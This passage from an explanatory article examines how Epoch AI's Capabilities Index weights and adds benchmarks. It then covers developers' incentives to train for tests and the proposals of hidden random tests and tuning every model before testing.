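The fit also determines how much each test counts. The formula implies that, if tests are equally noisy, a test's influence on a model's rating is roughly proportional to α² × p × (1 − p), where p is the model's expected score on that test. For a model rated near 145, ARC-AGI therefore counts about seven times as much as WeirdML. A test has about a fifth as much influence on the rating of a model expected to score 95% as on that of a model expected to score 50%. Saturated tests therefore lose most of their influence on strong models' ratings but still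 help to distinguish weak models from each other.

### How a new test joins the scale

A new test can be added to the index because some models have taken both it and the old tests. Suppose the old tests put two models at 140 and 150, and these models score 20% and 60% on a new benchmark. Solving the formula for the two unknowns gives the benchmark a slope of 0.18 and a difficulty of 147.7. If a third model gets nearly everything right on the old tests, they can't measure how far ahead it is, but a score of 85% on the new benchmark puts its capability at about 157.

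Fitting the model does not determine the scale's zero point or unit, because adding ten to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once defined the Celsius scale. It says it may revisit these two anchors.

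Because the fit uses all the data at once, a new result can shift the ratings of models that nobody has retested. Epoch AI rated GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4 in May 2026 and at 161.7 in September. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this revision equals about two months of progress. The switch to the Bayesian method may account for some of the revision.

### What training for one test would achieve

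Training for a single test raises a model's rating only slightly if the model has results on many tests. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten equally noisy tests, each with a slope of 0.21, and its developer raises one score to 80%. If the tests' difficulties and slopes stay the same, the model's rating rises by about 0.6 points. With only four tests, it rises by about 1.5 points.

If every developer trained for the same test and gained equally, the fit would mostly lower the test's estimated difficulty. But newer models are more likely than older ones to have had such training, and this can increase the test's influence. Take a test with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.1, on which models with capabilities of 140 and 150 should score 38% and 62%. If training for the test raises the stronger model's score to 80%, and other tests hold both capability estimates steady, the estimated slope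 rises to 0.19. Since a test's influence depends on the square of its slope, the test now has over three times as much influence on models near its difficulty. But uneven training would also make the test look noisier, which would reduce its influence. Epoch AI's documentation doesn't discuss this possibility.

### Who chooses the tests

The 2025 paper used 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Overview* counted 41 in June 2026, and by September Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59, with ratings for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the 59 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards and relies on developers' reports for the other 14.

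Epoch AI chooses the benchmarks in the index. It looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it considers how easy they are to maintain. It has also added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. It publishes no formula for weighing these criteria, so its changes to the set are discretionary, like those of Hugging Face and Artificial Analysis.

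Epoch AI also does not keep every old test. LiveBench, VideoMME, OSUniverse and the Factorio Learning Environment were among the paper's 39 benchmarks but are missing from the September list. SWE-bench Verified is still on the list, despite its known faults.

Several smaller decisions also affect the ratings:

- A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after Epoch AI has adjusted them for guessing and known errors. Once it qualifies, all its scores count.
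- Where Epoch AI knows a benchmark's error rate, it raises the scores to compensate. It found errors in 43% of the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, so a raw score of 40% becomes about 70%.
- If a model has results at several effort settings, only the highest score on each benchmark counts. As with private testing on Chatbot Arena, this favours models with more attempts.

Dividing one test into two similar halves also practically doubles its weight, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, even though the questions are the same. FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4 are separate entries in the index, as are ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The tests in each pair differ in difficulty, which is a good reason to separate them, but listing them separately still gives their subjects more influence.

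### Dropping tests and changing the anchor

Ho and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the choice of benchmarks by refitting their statistical model 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. In the main analysis, the best AI models improved by 0.55 units a year on the paper's own scale. Across the 100 refits, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

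This is good evidence that the overall pace of progress doesn't depend on a few tests. It is less useful for judging a leaderboard, because the paper doesn't report how often the order of the leading models changed. Sha and Zhao found that the top model on the Open LLM Leaderboard could change even when most of the ranking stayed the same. Removing tests at random is also a milder challenge than letting a curator systematically favor one kind of test.

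The paper anchored its scale to a benchmark instead of two models, setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. Anchoring to other benchmarks usually changed the estimated capabilities very little. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the scores about as well as the S-shaped curve. The data therefore give little reason to prefer one over the other, although the two imply different ratings for models with scores near 0% or 100%.

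### The test for gaming

The researchers also used the method to look for signs that developers were training for particular benchmarks or publishing only their best scores. If developers were doing either, models should appear more capable on the benchmarks developers care about than on others.

The paper classed a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) had published its own model's score on it. SWE-bench Verified was in this group, for example, and SimpleBench was not. Benchmarks that none of the eight had reported tended to be newer and harder, so the researchers kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. This left nine optimized-for benchmarks, which they compared with the ten unreported ones that had results for the most models.

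They then estimated each model's capability separately from each group. Two separate fits have two separate scales, so the researchers put one benchmark in both groups and gave it the same difficulty and slope in each fit. They repeated this with every benchmark in the shared role, took the average difference between the models' two ratings each time, and averaged the results. (The paper refers to 20 shared benchmarks here, although its two groups contain 19.)

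Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the benchmarks that developers had reported, which the paper equates with two months of progress. This is about three points on the ECI scale, judging by the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which was about one unit in the paper and 24 points in the index in May 2026.

To see whether chance could explain the difference, Ho and colleagues ran a permutation test. For each shared benchmark, they randomly split the others into two equal groups 100 times and measured the difference each time. The p-value is the proportion of random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. It ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. They therefore found no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

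### What the test could have missed

A substantial effect could have escaped a test of this size. An average p-value of 0.22 for a difference of 0.12 implies that the random differences had a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.16 units, depending on whether the researchers counted differences in both directions. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true difference would have had to be about 0.27 to 0.39 units. That is six to eight months of progress at the paper's average rate, or roughly 7 to 9 ECI points. By comparison, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points in the first five months of 2026. (The calculation is rough, since it assumes that the random differences follow a normal distribution and treats the average p-value as the result of a single test.)

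More benchmarks would help with this problem but not with another, which is caused by how the two scales are linked. Suppose models X and Y are equally capable and score the same on the shared benchmark, but X's developer has trained it for every other test in the first group. The fit for that group has to place X above Y, but their equal scores on the shared benchmark keep their average fixed. X is therefore rated too high and Y too low by about the same amount, and the average difference between the two fits stays near zero. If both developers had trained equally for the tests, the fit would have rated the tests as easier. The average difference could still move away from zero if some models had no score on the shared benchmark, but an average over all models is a poor way to detect gaming. It would be more informative to compare the gap between X and Y across the two groups.

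The classification is also crude. A developer may publish a score on a test it never trained for, or train for a test and not publish a disappointing score. A single report from one developer puts a benchmark in the first group for every model. The comparison also can't reveal whether practice on coding tasks raises scores on coding tests in both groups.

Epoch AI does report signs that some developers game benchmarks. It says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because the developers of open-weight models try harder to raise scores on public ones. The ECI may therefore understate the gap between open and closed models. The paper's average over all models could easily have hidden such a difference between the two groups of developers.

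The paper compared tests that developers had reported with tests they hadn't. Neither finding concerns changes to the index, and the paper did not examine whether developers put more effort into a test after it was added to a suite.

### What the fit cannot settle

Epoch AI can fit a test's difficulty, but it must still judge whether the ability the test measures belongs in the index. *Domain-specific ECI* shows how much this choice can matter. It keeps the tests' difficulties and slopes from the main index but rates each model on its maths or software results alone. In Epoch AI's example, a model rates 160 on maths and 155 overall. Cybersecurity needed a separate fit with 34 additional benchmarks, because the main index contained almost no cybersecurity tests.

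The same example shows why missing results matter. If Epoch AI had only the model's maths scores, it would rate the model five points too high, or about four months of progress. The method can compare models that have taken different tests, but it assumes that one number describes each model well enough to predict its missing results. Ho and colleagues recognise that this is a simplification, and cite an analysis by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI that found a second pattern in the scores. Models with this pattern, which is common among Claude models, are strong at coding but weak at vision and maths. Such a model would get a higher rating if most of its available results came from coding tests.

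Developers can influence which results are available. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that company announcements have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish what their models can do, and that each developer highlights its own selection of benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering scores. It protects against this mainly by using its own tests and independent leaderboards, which publish unflattering results too. The 14 benchmarks that still depend on developers' reports are mostly old ones such as GSM8K and HellaSwag. Today's strongest models have saturated many of these, so selective reporting on them should affect older and weaker models more.

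Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models appear in the index, funded the 2025 paper, and members of its AGI Safety & Alignment team helped write it. Epoch AI says the index is its own independent product and that Epoch has full rights over it. Epoch also publishes the code, so an outsider can change the list of benchmarks and see whether Google's or any other developer's models move up or down.

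## Two proposals: hidden random tests and tuning every model before testing

Epoch AI's statistical fit adjusts for a test's difficulty after developers have decided what to train for. Two mathematical papers propose ways for a curator to influence that decision in advance. One paper's method is to draw tests at random from a hidden collection, and the other's is to give every model the same practice before testing it.

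### Why a published suite rewards narrow training

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, describes a game between an evaluator and one model developer. F is the set of all tasks that matter to society, and each task has a weight µ, such as its share of real use. A model's value to society is the weighted average of its scores on F. The evaluator wants to maximise this value but knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know others, for instance from its private safety tests.

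First, the evaluator announces how it will choose tests and turn the results into a score. The developer then builds its model. Finally, the evaluator picks the tests and publishes the score, which is the developer's reward.

If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tests, the developer gains nothing from improving at a task the list doesn't cover. Suppose society needs coding, legal work and Swahili translation equally, but the evaluator has tests only for coding and law. For the same money, the developer can raise its coding score by 6 points or its Swahili score by 9. Only the coding gain would raise the published average, by 3 points. The developer therefore chooses coding, although improving Swahili translation would help users more.

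Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list of tasks can guarantee the best model for society when the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. This is a worst-case result, meaning that for any list there is some set of needs it fails to reward. A published list could still work well if training for the listed tasks also improved performance on other tasks.

### When secrecy rewards breadth

In the proposed alternative, the evaluator keeps its tasks secret and scores the model on only one, drawn at random. The developer has to guess what the tasks are. If it thinks coding, law and Swahili are equally likely, training for coding raises its expected score by 2 points and training for Swahili raises it by 3, so it now chooses Swahili. This incentive depends on the developer overestimating what the evaluator knows, because the evaluator has no Swahili test.

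The result therefore depends on the developer's beliefs. Truong and colleagues prove that the model's value to society falls short of the best possible value by at most:

4B × TV(µ, belief)

B is the largest difference between any two models' scores on a single task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the developer expects 50% coding, 30% law and 20% Swahili but society needs a third of each, the distance is about 0.17 and the bound is 0.67B. The shortfall cannot exceed B, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. A developer that expects only coding tests will train for coding whether or not the evaluator hides the list.

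Secrecy matters more here than the random draw. A developer that cared only about its expected score would have the same incentive if the evaluator secretly ran every task in its collection and averaged the results. Drawing only a few tasks is useful mainly because each round then reveals less of the collection.

Artificial Analysis gives private tests most of the weight in its index, but it names them and describes what they measure, so developers face little of the uncertainty that this incentive requires.

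### Noise and leaks

A score based on one random task is too noisy for a leaderboard. If the evaluator averages k tasks, the standard error of the score is about σ/√k, where σ is the standard deviation of the model's scores across tasks. With a σ of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for one task, 4.5 for 20 tasks and 2 for 100 tasks. Some of this noise cancels when every model takes the same tasks, but leading models are often only a point or two apart.

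Using more tasks reduces the noise but also tells the developer more about the collection. To measure this cost, Truong and colleagues assume that the developer knows every task in F, starts with beliefs that match society's needs, and learns after each round which tasks the evaluator used. After t rounds it has seen kt tasks, and it revises its beliefs to match them. The shortfall is then at most:

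4B × kt / (kt + |F|)

Here |F| is the number of tasks in F. The table works this out for 1,000 tasks and 20 tests per round.

| Rounds | Tasks seen | Weight the developer gives to what it has seen | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 9% | 0.36B |
| 16 | 320 | 24% | 0.97B |
| 50 | 1,000 | 50% | 2B |

The shortfall can't exceed B, so the bound is uninformative from the 17th round onwards, and the figure of 2B after 50 rounds does not predict harm. (A tighter version of the same proof halves every figure, which would keep the bound informative until the 50th round.) With five tests per round instead of 20, the bound after 16 rounds would be 0.30B, but the score would be twice as noisy.

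### Why the evaluator must add new kinds of task

Leaks do lasting harm only if the evaluator's collection is biased. In the example, a developer that sees only coding and law tests will start to doubt that it will be tested on Swahili. Once it puts the chance of a Swahili test below 25%, coding becomes the better investment again. New coding and law questions would not change this. The benchmark LiveBench updates its tasks monthly, which makes memorised answers less useful, but developers can still learn which kinds of task to expect.

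Truong and colleagues therefore add a correction step. In each round, the evaluator discovers a gap in its coverage, with larger gaps more likely to be found, and moves a fraction ρ of the tests' total weight to tasks around that gap. If ρ is 0.1, only about 35% of the weight is still on the original mix after ten rounds. With this step, the evaluator tries to correct its bias before the developer learns to exploit it.

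The paper says that correction can restore the right incentives "asymptotically", but its bound includes an error term that does not shrink with time. That term is zero only if the added tasks, taken together, match society's needs. In one simulated case, the term is about 0.4, while the models' value to society ranges from roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the theorem guarantees very little even if the incentives turn out well.

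For the simulations, the researchers estimated eight underlying skills from 48 models' answers to 13,542 MMLU-Pro questions. A simulated developer had a fixed budget to divide among the skills. Of the 400 questions in the pool, the evaluator knew only the 90 that required four or fewer skills.

When the evaluator published its tasks, the developer trained for those four skills, and publishing more of the 90 tasks did not help. When the evaluator hid the tasks, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible model. Over 200 rounds without correction, the shortfall kept growing, and grew faster when the evaluator used more tasks per round. With correction, the shortfall rose at first and then fell.

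The size of the effect is unclear. One plot shows a shortfall of at most about 0.006 in any round, but another, which covers more settings, shows totals that average about 0.04 per round in the worst cases. The simulated developer also behaves as the theory assumes, so the experiment checks the mathematics but can't show how a real company would respond.

The paper's formula for the best number of tasks per round is only a rough guide. In one simulated case it gave about 10 tasks, when the best number was 3. In another it gave about 12, when the best number was 34, although a wide range of numbers did almost as well.

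A simulation by an overlapping team gives more mixed results for private tests. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) modelled six developers, an evaluator, consumers, funders, a regulator and the media. Making benchmarks private brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few, depending on which skills the hidden weights rewarded.

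In practice, correction may be slow. Truong and colleagues note that Stanford's HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while other researchers produced hundreds a year. Artificial Analysis has revised its suite much faster, but revising quickly helps only if the new tests fill gaps.

### Why an ordinary leaderboard may never settle

Chen and colleagues assume that every developer knows the test, and ask whether competition on it can reach a stable outcome. They treat each AI model as having a fixed underlying quality, which the developers know and the curator does not. A developer can raise its score through benchmark-specific training, and its payoff is the reward for its rank minus the cost of that training. A stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, is one in which no developer could do better by changing only how much of this training it does.

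Suppose model A scores 71 and model B scores 70, first place is worth $10 million more than second, and each extra point costs $1 million. B's developer can overtake A for slightly more than $1 million, so it does. A's developer responds, and the two keep raising their scores until A reaches 80. B's developer would now have to spend over $10 million in total to win a $10 million prize, so it does better by spending nothing. But then A's developer has no reason to spend either, and once it stops, B's developer can overtake A cheaply again.

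In their general proof, Chen and colleagues show that better models rank higher in any stable outcome. The developer in last place therefore gains nothing by training for the test and should stop. The developer above it can then stop without losing its place, and so on up to the top, so the only possible stable outcome is one in which nobody trains for the test. If any developer could then overtake the next one for less than the extra reward, that outcome is not stable either, so no stable outcome exists.

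The paper's theorem rules out a Nash equilibrium under current benchmarks only when overtaking a competitor takes little effort relative to the reward, and only among outcomes in which each developer settles on a definite amount of training. The abstract makes the broader claim that current benchmarks create games with no Nash equilibrium. Contests like this often have equilibria in which competitors choose their level of effort at random, and the paper does not examine those.

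The result also depends on developers being rewarded for rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) assumes instead that developers maximise their win rate against rivals. A small improvement then brings a small gain rather than a sudden jump in reward, and a stable outcome exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough.

Their data give mixed evidence on whether developers now have more reason to train for a test. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place in the Arena's ratings shrank by 53%, which would tend to make overtaking easier. But usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, spread across more developers. That suggests the rewards don't all go to the winner, and in the model of Chen and colleagues, developers have less reason to train for a test when rewards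 fall gradually from rank to rank.

### How equal practice changes the incentive

Chen and colleagues study a remedy called "tune-before-test", in which the curator trains every submitted model for the same number of steps on task data, then tests it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used similar tuning to compare existing models. In tune-before-test, the curator announces the tuning in advance, so developers can take it into account.

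Tuning every model before testing relies on diminishing returns. If a score rises with the logarithm of total training, the first 100 steps add about 140 times as much as another 100 steps after the first 3,000. A developer that has already trained for the test therefore loses most of its advantage once the other models are tuned, and it gains little from further training.

The theorem requires four conditions:

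- A better model scores higher than a worse one after the same amount of training.
- More training never lowers a score, but each step adds no more than the last, and the score eventually levels off.
- The extra training that a worse model needs to match a better one does not shrink as the target score rises.
- The cost of training grows at least in proportion to its amount.

Under these conditions, more tuning by the curator never reduces the effort a developer needs to overtake a competitor. Once that effort is at least as great as the extra reward at every rank, no developer gains by training for the test, and the ranking follows underlying quality.

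However, the conditions can hold even when no amount of tuning would achieve this. Suppose the worse model always needs 500 more training steps to match the better one. This satisfies every condition, but after both models are tuned for 3,000 steps, the worse model still needs only 500 more to catch up. Tuning discourages training for the test only if this gap grows as both models train.

In the case study, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on Winogrande and fitted a curve to each model's scores. Without tuning, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would take at least 384,668 extra steps. Each step uses eight examples, so a developer would need about 3.1 million examples to undo the effect of the 24,000 used to tune each model.

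The researchers calculated the larger figure from the fitted curves and did not train any model for that long. They also used model size as a stand-in for quality and compared models of very different sizes. On HellaSwag, no amount of further training let a smaller model catch up with a larger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real competitors are likely to be closer in quality, which would make it easier for one to overtake another.

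The paper's rule of thumb for choosing the amount of tuning looks too optimistic. It implies that about four steps of tuning would be enough when moving up a rank is worth 1,000 steps of training, and at most about 40 when it is worth 10,000. But on the fitted curves, even after 500 steps of tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model needs only 5,890 more steps to catch the next larger one, so its developer would still gain by training for the 10,000-step reward.

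### Access, cost and missing training data

To tune a model, a curator needs its weights or a way to train it remotely. Chen and colleagues used open-weight models, as did Wang and Heckel (2026) in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*. The developers of closed models could do the tuning themselves, but the curator would have to trust them to use the agreed data and number of steps. The training data would also show developers what kind of task to expect on the test, which the curator may want to keep secret.

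The extra time is a smaller obstacle. When Wang and Heckel timed a small model on GSM8K, testing alone took 19 minutes, while tuning and testing together took over ten hours, about 32 times as long.

The choice of training data is harder to settle. When Wang and Heckel tuned one model on four datasets of 1,000 examples each, its accuracy on a set of 500 math problems varied by more than 16%. A curator who picks the tuning data could therefore change the ranking without changing the test, which is another form of discretion. Some benchmarks have no suitable training data. MMLU's official training material is mostly reading comprehension, although the test covers general knowledge.

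Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one question with a known answer. It first trains the model on that question, then on the benchmark's other questions, using the model's most common answer to each as the correct one. This took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, and accuracy varied by less than 1% with the choice of the first question. It also made the models' rankings on two math benchmarks more alike, raising the correlation between them from 0.58 to 0.91. This result is better evidence for tuning than the theorem because it comes from real scores, but it covers only models that anyone can download.

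The alternative doesn't suit programming, where correct programs can look different and the most common program may be wrong. Wang and Heckel have not yet extended it to agentic tasks, which are a large part of current suites. Training tasks exist for command-line work, but a curator would need similar tasks for every new kind of agentic test.

Tuning also turns a benchmark score into an estimate of how good a model could become with more training. That is useful to a company that plans to train the model further, but most people use a model as its developer supplies it. If the developer has already trained it well for those users' work, tuning every rival for the same work would hide a real advantage.

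### Trust in a curator who hides tests

Hidden tests are practical for closed models, but users have to trust the curator. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues warn that a company that sells services to developers might shape a private benchmark to suit its customers. They recommend keeping the questions and answers secret but publishing what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does. Similarly, the publisher of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, keeps the questions confidential but releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

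This compromise fits poorly with the first proposal. The random hidden test rewards breadth only while developers are unsure which kinds of task to expect, and the more of the design is published for outsiders to check, the easier those tasks are to predict.

Hiding the weights might be easier to reconcile with outside scrutiny. The same paper describes a 2018 economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces that it will choose at random between two sets of weights for a worker's tasks. The worker then spreads effort across the tasks. This can work better than any fixed, published weights if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about which tasks suit them. A leaderboard's curator could publish its tests and two possible sets of weights, then draw one set at random after developers submit their models. Outsiders could check everything in advance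 except the draw, but developers would still have no reason to train for anything outside the suite.

### Lobbying under either proposal

Both papers assume that developers compete only through their models, whereas Esposito and Zhang's model includes a developer that tries to influence the choice of tests.

With hidden tests, developers could exploit the correction step. Truong and colleagues suggest that evaluators could find gaps through user complaints, assuming that worse failures produce more complaints. But a developer could submit its own complaints about tasks on which its rivals do badly. If the evaluator acted on them, the suite would move towards that developer's strengths instead of society's needs, and the theorem would no longer apply. Secrecy also makes inside information more valuable. If a developer learned that the hidden collection covered only coding and law, it could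 train for coding while its rivals spent money on Swahili.

Tuning every model before testing makes training for a test less rewarding, but developers still benefit from getting a favourable test into the suite. If model A is better at coding and model B at science, A will lead on a coding test after tuning and B on a science test. B's developer can no longer make up for the choice of a coding test by training for it, so it has more reason to care which test the curator adds. It might use the money it saves on training to lobby the curator, though neither paper shows that it would. A curator who adopted either proposal would still need separate rules to limit developers' influence over the choice of tests.
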